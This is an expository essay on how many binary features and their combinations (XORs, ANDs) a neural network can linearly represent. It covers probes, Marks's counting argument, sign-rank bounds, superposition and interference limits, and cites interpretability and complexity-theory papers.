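# Combinations of features and how many of them a neural network can represent

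## Binary features, their combinations, and three senses of "represent"

A neural network computes its output by passing lists of numbers through a sequence of layers. These numbers are unlabeled, and interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input they carry. Many of the properties they look for are yes-or-no, such as whether a text is in French or whether a picture contains a dog. Such properties can be combined into new ones. For example, "has positive sentiment" and "is about football" can form "is a positive text about football" or "has one of the two properties but not both". The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of properties. Whether a network represents these combinations as well as the properties themselves depends a good deal on what "represent" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

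### Activations, layers and directions

At any one place inside a network, an input produces a list of d numbers called the activation vector, where d is the width of the network at that place. We can picture the vector as a point in a space with d axes, so every text has its own position there.

A layer computes a new activation vector from the old one. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

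A basic feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, used as a starting point for counting. Its value is 1 when true and 0 when false. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function of the text alone, so a text can be about football whether or not any network detects this.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the account in which each feature has a direction, a vector with d coordinates, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If "positive sentiment" has direction u and "about football" has direction v, a positive text about football has the activation vector u + v, plus whatever its other features contribute. This account is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey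 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase.

Researchers usually look for a feature by fitting a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the d activations. They choose the weights that best predict the feature on labelled inputs, and usually set a cut-off above which the probe classifies the feature as present. The weights also define a direction in the d-dimensional activation space, but it may differ from the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the two directions are almost perpendicular for every feature, yet every reading is still accurate.

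### Two features on a square

In the smallest useful case, a place in the network has width 2 and its activation vector is (a, b), where a is the binary feature "positive sentiment" and b is "about football". The four kinds of text, one for each combination of a and b, lie at the four corners of a square.

| Text | a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
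| Delighted restaurant review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gloomy match report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jubilant match report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND is true when both features are true, OR is true when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one is. For more than two features, XOR is also called parity, and it is true when an odd number of them are true.

AND, OR and XOR are all interactions. An interaction is a function of two or more basic features that is not a weighted sum of functions of fewer of them, and its order r is the number of features it joins. "Positive, about football and in French" is an interaction of order 3. The sum a + b depends on both features but is not an interaction, because it is a function of a plus a function of b. A function of two features can be tested by adding its values at (0,0) and (1,1), then subtracting its values at (1,0) and (0,1).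 The result is 0 for any function of a plus a function of b, 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. Neuroscientists apply the same criterion to brain cells. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category in the human brain*, an interaction is a response to a combination that is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

The line a + b = 1.5 separates the corner of the square where AND is true from the other three, and the line a + b = 0.5 separates the corner where OR is false from the other three. No line separates the corners where XOR is true from those where it is false. For any weighted sum, the scores at (1,0) and (0,1) add up to the same total as the scores at (0,0) and (1,1). If both XOR-true corners scored above some cut-off and both XOR-false corners scored at or below it, the two totals would have to differ. A line can get at most three corners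 right, which is 75% accuracy when the four are equally common. Single-layer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, had only a single weighted sum with a cut-off, and XOR is the simplest yes-or-no function that this cannot compute. The textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* says this finding helped cause the slump in neural network research from roughly 1969 to 1986.

Two binary features have four possible combinations, which can be drawn as the corners of a square. Each corner can be marked true or false, so there are sixteen yes-or-no functions of two features. A straight line can separate the true corners from the false ones for fourteen of these functions, but not for XOR or its negation.

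### One extra coordinate

Suppose now that the activation vector has a third coordinate, which holds a XOR b. The four kinds of text move to (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). These points no longer lie in one plane, so for any four values we assign to them, some weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant gives exactly those values. All sixteen functions can therefore be read exactly from the same vector.

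A coordinate that holds the AND does the same job, because of the identity

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab.

The product ab is the AND of a and b, since it is 1 only when both are 1. The XOR is a + b − 2ab, which is 1 at (1,0) and (0,1) and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 at (1,1). A network that carries a, b and ab therefore also carries the XOR, and one that carries a, b and the XOR also carries ab, which is half of a + b − (a XOR b). The OR is a + b − ab. Every function of two binary features has the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, because the four coefficients can be chosen to match the function's values at the four possible inputs. The workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) give the general version, that any function of N binary features can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of them.

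*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) notes that ReLU(a + b − 1) equals the product ab when a and b are each 0 or 1. One neuron is enough, provided that the layer also passes a and b along.

Animal brains face a similar constraint if later cells respond to weighted sums of earlier cells' activity. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* concerns a task in which the direction of a reward is the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder cannot recover that direction from cells that each carry information about a single cue, but it can from cells that carry information about the XOR.

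Ten of the sixteen functions are interactions, and adding a single coordinate makes all ten readable. The number of interactions an observer can read from a network is therefore a different quantity from the number of coordinates or directions that hold them, and anyone estimating how much a network contains has to specify which one they mean.

One also has to specify which features are basic. If c = a XOR b, then a = b XOR c, so any two of the three can serve as the starting pair. Lee and colleagues describe a case where this mattered, an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. But "black" is the XOR of "mine" and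 "White is to move". Someone who took colour and turn as the basic features would have classed ownership as an interaction, whereas the activations fit treating ownership as basic and colour as the interaction.

### Threshold-readable, value-readable, used

In the loosest of the three senses, a feature is threshold-readable if some weighted sum of the activations falls on the correct side of a cut-off for every input considered. In a stricter sense, a feature is value-readable if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, equals the feature's value to within a stated error. Hänni and colleagues give both definitions and require the error bound to hold on every input. If the permitted error is below 1/2, every value-readable feature is also threshold-readable, because a cut-off at 1/2 classifies every input correctly.

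The converse is false, as AND on the plain square shows. If all four inputs are equally likely, the weighted sum that fits AND with the least mean squared error is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4. At the four corners it equals −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, while AND is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it is off by 1/4 at every corner. The mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of AND is 3/16, so the weighted sum explains 2/3 of the variance. Yet with a cut-off at 1/2, the same sum classifies every corner correctly. For XOR, the best weighted sum is the constant 1/2, which explains none of the variance and cannot separate the inputs where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0.

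A change of notation shows where the 2/3 comes from. Let u be −1 when a is true and +1 when it is false, and let v do the same for b. Then

a AND b = 1/4 − u/4 − v/4 + uv/4, and a XOR b = 1/2 − uv/2.

The terms u, v and uv are parity functions, which are products of a chosen set of features written as +1 and −1. When all inputs are equally likely, these functions are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) explains this standard fact using AND as an example. The variance of any function is then the sum of its squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. For AND, this sum has three terms of 1/16 each, one from each single feature and one from the pair. For XOR, all of the variance comes from the pair.

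These figures depend heavily on the four inputs being equally likely. If each feature is instead true on one text in ten, independently of the other, the best weighted sum explains about 18% of the variance of AND and about 78% of the variance of XOR, which reverses their ranking. XOR does better because a + b equals XOR except on texts with both properties, and those are now rare. The change in frequencies does not affect what a cut-off can separate, so a line still isolates AND perfectly and still cannot isolate XOR. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measure recovery by the share of variance explained, averaged over the inputs, and a good score on this measure is compatible with failure on an uncommon combination.

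Being able to read a feature's value, and not just which side of a cut-off it falls on, matters when a later layer has to combine features. Suppose one coordinate lies between 0 and 1, above 0.5 for every positive text and below 0.5 for every other text, and a second coordinate does the same for football. Both features are threshold-readable. Texts at (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) are not positive football texts, but a text halfway between them, at (0.7, 0.7), is. A weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends, so it cannot be above a cut-off if both ends are below it, and the AND is therefore not threshold-readable. Hänni and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for some features that are only threshold-readable, the AND is still not threshold-readable after a further layer of neurons. The common claim that a network which represents two features automatically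 represents their AND is true on the square, where the values are exactly 0 or 1, but can fail elsewhere.

Neither kind of readability shows that the network uses the feature. The researcher supplies the probe, and later layers may not use the information it reads. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation, which a successful probe can establish, from using it, which requires an intervention to establish. A feature is used if changing the activation vector along the feature's direction changes later computation in the way the feature's meaning predicts. For example, if the activation vector is (a, b, a XOR b) and every neuron in the next layer has a weight of zero on the third coordinate, a probe can read the XOR without error, but flipping that coordinate doesn't change the output.

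AND on the plain square poses a different problem for this test. The probe that finds it weighs a and b equally, so pushing the activations along that direction also raises or lowers "positive" and "about football". If the output then changes, the network may be using the AND or the two parts separately, and the experiment doesn't show which. Conversely, the output can depend on an interaction that no linear probe finds at the place being studied. For example, a network can hold only (a, b) at one layer, compute ReLU(a + b − 1) at the next and output the XOR. Shi and colleagues' six-level scale for grading claims about features puts readability within a stated tolerance at the second level and a successful intervention at the fifth.

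The discussion so far covers only two features and a few functions of them. A language model plausibly tracks many thousands of properties, and N basic features have about 2^N combinations. If models represent combinations as well as basic features, how many things do they represent?

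## The counting argument and what it bounds

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, gave one answer in January 2024 while examining the claim that a language model which linearly represents two features also linearly represents their XOR, even when it has no evident use for it. He called this claim "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX, and had just failed to refute it with linear probes on a real model. By "linearly represents" he meant only that some linear probe classifies the feature accurately, which is close to saying that the feature is threshold-readable.

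Suppose the model linearly represents three basic features, a, b and c. By RAX, it also linearly represents a XOR b. Applying RAX again to a XOR b and c gives the three-way XOR. With N basic features, repeating this step gives the XOR of every group of them, and there are about 2^N groups. This takes few rounds, because each round doubles the number of features that can be combined, so five rounds reach XORs of 32 features. A model thought to track N features would therefore track exponentially many. If each one takes up a separate direction, the model also needs exponentially more capacity. Marks offered this as a reason for surprise and said it was not a proof.

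The counting argument infers an amount of capacity from the number of feature combinations. That number is easy to state exactly, but the capacity depends on what an observer must be able to read and which inputs can occur.

### The exact counts

Each feature is either in a group or out of it, so N features form 2^N groups. One group is empty and N contain a single feature, which leaves 2^N − N − 1 groups of two or more features. Each of these groups has one XOR and one AND, so there are 2^N − N − 1 XORs and the same number of ANDs. C(N,r) of each have order r, where C(N,r) is the number of ways to choose r features from N.

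For N = 3, the formula gives 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 XORs: a XOR b, a XOR c, b XOR c and a XOR b XOR c. Three features have eight possible inputs, and a yes-or-no function can be true or false at each, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. A weighted sum of a, b and c with a cut-off can compute 104 of them. In general, N features have 2^N possible inputs and 2^(2^N) yes-or-no functions.

| N | Pairs | Triples | XORs of two or more features | All yes-or-no functions |
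|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 256 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 | about 10^308 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 | about 10^315,653 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10^301 | 2^(2^1,000) |

The XOR of two XORs is always in this collection. For example, (a XOR b) XOR (b XOR c) is a XOR c, because the two copies of b cancel. RAX therefore yields only 2^N functions. But a probe can also take weighted sums, and every function of N binary features is a weighted sum of the 2^N parity functions. If all the XORs are value-readable without error, so are all 2^(2^N) functions. So the last column of the table can describe what an observer could read from a network that holds only 2^N independent numbers, and that is still the most generous way to count what the network contains.

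### Why a count is not yet a cost

The number of threshold-readable combinations can be large even when the network has computed none of them, as ANDs show. If the activation vector consists of only the N basic features, one per coordinate, then d = N, and we can read the AND of r chosen features by adding their coordinates and setting the cut-off at r − 1/2. The sum is r when all the chosen features are true and at most r − 1 otherwise, so the readout is right on every input. The same method works for every group of features, so all 2^N ANDs are threshold-readable in N dimensions.

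Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, give the exact minimum number of dimensions for an equivalent table, the ORs of all groups of N features. The minimum is N + 1 if the cut-off counts as one of the numbers that a readout combines, and N if it doesn't. Swapping true and false throughout turns the ORs into ANDs, so the minimum for the ANDs is the same.

The margin of these ANDs shrinks as they combine more features. If we scale the readout weights to length 1, the activation vectors nearest the boundary of an AND of r features are 1/(2√r) away from it. That distance is 0.35 for two features, 0.1 for 25 and 0.05 for 100. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every coordinate, the AND of two features is almost never wrong, but the AND of 25 features is wrong about one time in six on the inputs nearest the boundary.

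It can also be possible to read an AND with a threshold even though a weighted sum of the basic features approximates its values poorly. When all inputs are equally likely, the best weighted sum explains r/(2^r − 1) of the variance of an order-r AND. This fraction is 2/3 for r = 2, as in the square, but falls to 3/7 for r = 3 and about 1% for r = 10.

### What does cost width

A table can show the real limits. It has one row for each function an observer wants to read and one column for each input that can occur. Each entry is the score the function's readout produces on that input. A readout is a weighted sum of d activations plus a constant, so every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 rows, one for each activation and one filled with 1s. The table's rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others, is therefore at most d + 1.

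If all 2^N inputs can occur, an observer can read every function of the features only if d + 1 is at least 2^N, even if each readout only has to separate true inputs from false ones with a cut-off. The proof extends the argument about the square. If 2^N is larger than d + 1, we can assign each input a number λ, not all of them zero, so that the λs sum to zero and the activation vectors weighted by the λs also sum to zero. These conditions are d + 1 homogeneous linear equations in 2^N unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists. Let f be the function that is true exactly where λ is positive. For any readout, a weighted average of the scores on the true inputs of f equals a weighted average of the scores on its false inputs, so no cut-off can separate them. On the square, λ is +1 at the two corners where XOR is true and −1 at the other two.

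Reading the exact values of just the basic features and their XORs requires as many dimensions as reading those of all functions. The 2^N parity functions, including the constant function, are uncorrelated when all inputs are equally likely, so none is a weighted sum of the others and the table has rank 2^N. If the observer needs only interactions of order two and below, the same reasoning shows that d + 1 must be at least 1 + N + C(N,2).

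Allowing some error in the value does not greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total error of linear readouts for features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The non-constant parity functions meet these conditions, and every activation is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. So the fractions of variance that the readouts explain, summed over all the XORs and basic features, cannot exceed d. A readout that is never off by more than 1/4 explains at least 3/4 of an XOR's variance, so each XOR read this accurately takes up at least three quarters of a dimension.

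Threshold-reading the XORs is cheaper, and its cost is harder to establish. Write +1 in the table where an XOR is false and −1 where it is true. The observer needs a table of scores with the same signs, and mathematicians call the smallest possible rank of such a table the sign-rank. Forster (2002), in *A linear lower bound on the unbounded error probabilistic communication complexity*, found the first strong lower bound on sign-rank for a specific table. In the form used by Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, an n × n table A of +1s and −1s has sign-rank of at least n/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The rows of the XOR table are perpendicular to one another and have length √n, so it stretches every vector by exactly √n. With n = 2^N, the bound is

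d + 1 ≥ 2^N / 2^(N/2) = 2^(N/2).

The proof relies on one fact from geometry. Each score is the inner product of two vectors with D = d + 1 dimensions. The vector for the XOR contains its weights and constant, and the vector for the input contains its activations and a 1.

1. Forster showed that a change of coordinates, followed by rescaling, can give all the input vectors length 1 and spread them evenly, without altering the sign of any score. "Evenly" means that for every XOR vector of length 1, the squared scores over the n inputs add up to n/D.
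2. These scores lie between −1 and 1, so each is at least as large in absolute value as its square. The absolute scores of each XOR therefore add up to at least n/D.
3. Multiplying every score by its entry in A gives its absolute value, because the signs agree. Over all n XORs the total is at least n²/D.
4. The same total cannot exceed n‖A‖, because A stretches no vector by more than ‖A‖ and all the vectors have length 1. Hence D is at least n/‖A‖.

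This lower bound may be some way below the true minimum width. For two features, it permits a width of 1, but the true minimum is 2. A width of 2 is enough if three of the four kinds of text are at the corners of a triangle and the fourth is inside it. A line can then separate any two of the four points from the other two, so a, b and a XOR b are all threshold-readable in the plane, which is not possible when the points form a square. However, no line can separate the middle point from the other three, so the function that is true only of that text is not threshold-readable. Alon and colleagues note that XOR tables for an even number N of features have sign-rank of at most 3^(N/2). The required width therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, but the exact rate is unknown.

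### The limits at a width of 5,120

Marks probed Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B, whose activation vectors have width 5,120, so d + 1 is 5,121. The table below gives the largest N these bounds allow when all 2^N inputs can occur.

| What must be readable | Exact value | Cut-off only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic features alone | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| XORs up to order two | 100 | 5,120 |
| XORs up to order three | 31 | 539 |
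| ANDs of every order | 12 | 5,120 |
| XORs of every order | 12 | 24 |
| Every function | 12 | 12 |

As the first row shows, superposition is impossible here even for basic features. Each feature's readout divides the space in two, and N such divisions of a space with fewer than N dimensions produce fewer than 2^N regions, so some combinations of features would have no region. The figure of 539 for order three comes from a version of Forster's bound for tables that are not square, which *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) states as √(rows × columns)/‖A‖. For any M different XORs on all inputs, this bound implies that d + 1 is at least √M.

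Several entries are upper limits that nobody has shown a network could reach. With 24 features, Forster's bound requires d + 1 to be at least 4,096, while the best construction by Alon and colleagues uses 3^12 = 531,441 dimensions. For 14 features, that construction needs 2,187 dimensions, and adding a fifteenth feature at most doubles this to 4,374. The true maximum for XORs of every order is therefore from 15 to 24 features. Allowing values to be off by up to 1/4 raises the limit for order two only from 100 features to 116.

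These numbers are so small because the readout must be linear. Shi and colleagues point out that width limits the number of distinguishable messages only once we fix the precision of each coordinate. If each of the 5,120 coordinates can take 2^16 distinguishable values, the vector can carry 81,920 bits, and a decoder of unlimited complexity could recover that many independent features and any function of them. But a later layer computes weighted sums before applying its nonlinear function, and a probe computes only weighted sums.

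The requirement that readouts make no errors matters just as much. Bindua and colleagues allow each XOR to be wrong on a small share ε of the inputs, whatever the distribution of inputs. The necessary width then drops to at most N^(O(√N log(1/ε))), where the O hides a constant factor. For large N this grows far more slowly than 2^(N/2), although the width must still be at least proportional to N. In their construction, the activation vector holds the ANDs of up to roughly √N log(1/ε) features, and weighted sums of these give XORs of every order with few errors. Because the constant is unspecified, the bound doesn't give a figure for a width of 5,120. Still, experiments produce accurate but imperfect probes, and even a 99% accurate probe for every XOR would not show that a network has exponentially many dimensions' worth of content.

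### Sparse inputs

All of these limits assume that every combination of features can occur. Real texts have few of the properties one could ask about. A page about football is usually not also a recipe, a contract and a poem. If at most s of the N features are true on any input, the number of possible inputs falls from 2^N to

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,s).

With N = 1,000 features and at most s = 2 true at once, there are 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 possible inputs. A table with one column per input has rank at most 500,501, so that many numbers are enough to read every function exactly, including the XOR of all 1,000 features. The XOR of any group of features equals their sum minus twice the sum of the ANDs of all pairs in the group. If one feature in the group is true, this gives 1, and if two are true, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. Three features are never true together, so ANDs of three or more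 features are always 0 and the formula doesn't need them.

The 2^1,000 XORs are still different functions, since any two of them differ on some input with a single true feature. They all lie in a space of 500,501 dimensions, much as a plane contains infinitely many directions. If s = 1, every AND is always false, every XOR is the sum of its features, and a network that represents the basic features also represents every combination of them.

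The number can still be large when features are sparse. At s = 2 it is about 98 times the width of LLaMA-2-13B, and at s = 20 it is about 3 × 10^41. Forster's bound, applied only to inputs that can occur, gives a minimum width for reading all the XORs of 1,000 features with thresholds. If at most two features can be true at once, d + 1 must be at least 708, and if at most three can be, it must be at least 12,910. LLaMA-2-13B's width of 5,120 meets the first minimum but not the second.

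For basic features, by contrast, sparsity lets a threshold read each feature from very few dimensions. If only one of 1,000 features can be true at a time, the 1,000 inputs with a true feature can sit at the corners of a regular polygon, with the input that has none at its centre. A line can cut off any single corner, so two dimensions are enough. Alon and colleagues show more generally that if at most s of N features are true at once, 2s + 1 numbers are enough, including the cut-off, no matter how large N is. But in a polygon of radius 1 with 1,000 corners, the margin is about 0.00001, and a network with ordinary rounding and noise could not rely on it. Proposals that networks store many features in overlapping directions use more dimensions than this so that later layers can tolerate the errors.

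### Short rules and arbitrary functions

Specifying what a network computes also takes information. The rule "for every pair of features, compute their AND" is equally short for any number of features, though with 1,000 features it produces 499,500 interactions. A network that follows this rule doesn't have to encode which pairs matter. If the network instead computes 1,000 particular pairs out of the 499,500, specifying them takes about 10,400 bits, which its parameters have to store. The network that computes fewer interactions therefore contains more information about its task. Shi and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare published results on ANDs. Some of those results concern the fixed all-pairs task, and others concern a network design that must be able to compute any list of pairs, where the number of parameter bits sets a limit.

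Specifying an arbitrary function of N features takes 2^N bits, one for its value at each input. A fixed architecture with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible settings, so it can represent at most that many different functions. With 13 billion 16-bit parameters, Pb is about 208 billion, which is between 2^37 and 2^38. Therefore, no architecture of this size can represent every function of 38 features.

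Claude Shannon had used the same kind of reasoning for electrical circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). Modern versions count circuits of logic gates. In the University of Washington lecture notes *tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments*, each gate in a circuit of G gates either takes one of the N features as its value or applies an operation to earlier gates, which allows at most 3G² + N choices. So there are at most (3G² + N)^G circuits, which is less than 2^(3G log₂ G) for the relevant sizes. If G is 2^N/(3N), then log₂ G is below N, and the number of circuits is below 2^(2^N). Since there are 2^(2^N) functions, some have no circuit of this size.

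Slightly smaller circuits can compute almost none of the functions. With 2^N/(4N) gates, they can compute at most 1 in 2^(2^(N−2)) of them, or 1 in 2^256 for ten features. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) give the sharper bound that most functions need about 2^N/N gates, and cite Lupanov's 1965 result that this many are enough for any function, up to lower-order terms. For 40 features, that is about 27 billion gates.

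Shannon's argument is not evidence against RAX, because XORs are among the easy functions. The XOR of N features takes only N − 1 two-input XOR gates, and only 2^N of the 2^(2^N) Boolean functions of N features are XORs of some subset of them. The argument does rule out a network of moderate size that could learn to compute whatever function of many features a task required. It also helps clarify what a probe contributes. Reading an arbitrary function from a vector of all 2^N XORs takes up to 2^N weights, which the researcher's fitting procedure supplies, so most of the information about the function is then in the probe.

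### Marks's two ways out

Marks's first reply to his own argument is that the XORs use no extra capacity. They might be linearly readable by accident, or as a side effect of some other computation the model needs. He compared this to ANDs, which are linearly readable whenever their parts are. This is not true of XORs, but a single pair requires only one extra non-additive coordinate, which the network may have computed for an unrelated reason. However, if all combinations of 25 features can occur, a width of 5,120 is too small for error-free readouts of all their XORs, however they arise.

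His other reply is that the model doesn't represent XORs of many features. It might represent a XOR b, a XOR c and b XOR c but not the XOR of all three. For 1,000 features, stopping at order two leaves 499,500 interactions instead of about 10^301. Marks saw a difficulty with this reply, because computing a XOR b from a and b looks just like computing the three-way XOR from a XOR b and c. A network that does the first for arbitrary pairs of features but never the second must somehow treat basic features differently from derived ones, for instance by giving basic features larger activations or by computing XORs only in its early layers.

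## The view that interactions are stored in overlapping directions

Both of Marks's replies avoid the problem of representing exponentially many interactions. Another view is that a network can store a great many of them, because a stored feature doesn't need its own dimension. On this view, the network stores M features, some basic and some derived, in M slightly overlapping directions, and M can be much larger than the width d. This arrangement is called superposition.

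Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store features in overlapping directions. They generated lists of 20 feature values, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list into five dimensions and then rebuilt it, using a ReLU at the output. When all the features were always active, the trained network kept the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it kept more of them, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

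An example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity and the ReLU both matter. Suppose a single number h = a − b stores two binary features, each independently true on a share p of inputs. Then ReLU(h) gives a and ReLU(−h) gives b, unless both features are true. For p = 0.1, these readouts explain 89% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains half at any p. But h is 0 when both features are true and when neither is, so no decoder can recover a AND b from h. A code can therefore lose the interaction between two features even when it stores each of them well. If later layers need the AND, the network has to store it as a further feature.

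### Why a network might store interactions

Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind researcher whose remarks prompted Marks's experiments, suggested why a network might store a XOR b alongside a and b. Doing so lets later layers read every function of the two, and he thought this might be useful enough for networks to store the XOR by default. In one of his examples, a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", and the answer is right exactly when "the statement is true" XOR "the answer is No" is true. He called the general claim speculation and added that the benefit might sometimes be too small to justify the extra dimension.

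The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested why a network might store interactions that have no known use. The early layers of a language model have no summary of the task, so they can't compute only the functions of the input that later layers will need. They might instead compute many arbitrary functions, from which later layers select the ones that suit the prompt. He compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network produces many nonlinear functions of its input and training adjusts only the readout. If he is right, XORs without a clear use should disappear from models that predict almost perfectly or that were trained to be sparse. Deleting such XORs from a model should also make it worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

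Neither motive is a reason to store XOR rather than AND, since storing the AND makes the same functions readable. The motives are stronger for pairs than for larger groups, because making every function of ten features readable takes 1,013 extra numbers, compared with one for a pair. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to help prediction much less than XORs of two.

### How many directions fit

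Only d directions can be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof. They draw M directions at random, setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every direction has length 1. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

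1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, two given directions overlap by ε or more, in either sense, with probability at most 2exp(−ε²d/2).
2. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps this much is at most the sum of the probabilities for each pair (the union bound), which is less than M² exp(−ε²d/2).
3. If M is at most exp(ε²d/4), that sum is less than 1. Some draw must then have every overlap below ε.

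For LLaMA-2-13B's width of 5,120, the formula gives about 360,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 10^22 at ε = 0.2. These are lower bounds, and the true maximum can be much higher. At ε = 0.05, for example, the formula gives only 25, although 5,120 perpendicular directions fit. The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. When M is much larger than d, at least one pair of directions must overlap by about 1/√d or more, which is 0.014 at this width.

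By this measure, a network has plenty of room for interactions. A thousand basic features and all their pairs make 500,500 stored features, which fit at a width of 5,120 with overlaps below 0.102. Adding all the triples raises the total to about 167 million, but the permitted overlap rises only to 0.122. Storing a direction for each of the 2^N combinations of N features requires a width of about 2.8N/ε², where ε is the permitted overlap, so the width grows only in proportion to N. At ε = 0.2, a width of 5,120 has room for every combination of 73 features.

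Yet the sign-rank bound means that a network of this width cannot make the XORs of every order readable for more than 24 features if all inputs can occur. So directions can fit even when the features they store are unreadable. These features are unreadable because many of them are active at the same time.

### Interference

When k stored features are active, the inner product of the activation vector with one feature's direction gives that feature's own value plus an error, called interference, from its overlaps with the other active features.

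If every overlap is below ε, the interference from k active features is below kε. A cut-off at 1/2 then reads every feature correctly as long as kε is at most 1/2. With 360,000 directions and overlaps below 0.1, this is guaranteed for any five active features. Allowing overlaps below 0.2 increases the number of directions to 10^22 but reduces the guarantee to any two active features.

This guarantee assumes that all the overlaps shift the reading the same way. With random directions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the interference from k active features has a standard deviation of √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude. For 50 active features at a width of 5,120, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a cut-off at 1/2 is about five standard deviations away. The typical case therefore needs a much smaller width than the worst case.

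### The width that linear reading needs

Garg and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, studied the worst case. They require one fixed set of directions and one fixed linear readout per feature to recover every feature's value to within ε, on every input with at most k nonzero feature values, each between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width proportional to k² log M is enough for M features. This follows from the packing argument, because overlaps below ε/k keep the total interference below ε, and M directions with overlaps that small fit in 4k² ln M/ε² dimensions.

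They also prove that the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(M/k), which nearly matches the upper bound. The proof examines the matrix of each readout's response to each feature, which has rank at most d. Showing that some directions overlap would not be enough, because a readout direction can differ from the direction of its feature.

1. A table with numbers near 1 on its diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, some readout responds to another feature by more than ε/k.
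2. The same holds within every subset of about M/(4k) features, so such interfering pairs occur throughout the table.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about how few connections a network of points can have if every large enough group contains one, shows that there are many such pairs. Some readout must then respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active produces an error greater than ε.

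The lower bound requires ε to be greater than √5 · k^(3/2)/√M. Some such condition is necessary because a width of M, with one dimension per feature, is always enough, so the required width can't keep growing as k². Garg and colleagues consider the condition minor because they have in mind k around log M. For k below √M, they prove a similar lower bound for binary features read with a cut-off. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to the readout therefore does not substantially reduce the required width.

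For most inputs, much less width is enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for a fixed set of active features, a width of order k log M suffices with high probability. For random directions and a cut-off at 1/2, we can derive a version with explicit constants. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−d/(8k)) that interference causes a given feature to be misread. Adding this up over M features gives at most 1/100 if

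d ≥ 8k ln(100M).

Since this holds for each input, then for any distribution of inputs, some set of directions at this width reads all M features correctly on at least 99% of inputs.

### Decoders that exploit sparsity

A nonlinear decoder can recover the feature values exactly with a width of order k log(M/k), even in the worst case. This is a classical result of compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This works if the directions satisfy restricted isometry, which means that combinations of a few directions have roughly the length they would have if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability. Shi and colleagues give a simple case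 where recovery fails. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another add up to zero, so an input with all three features active looks the same as an input with none.

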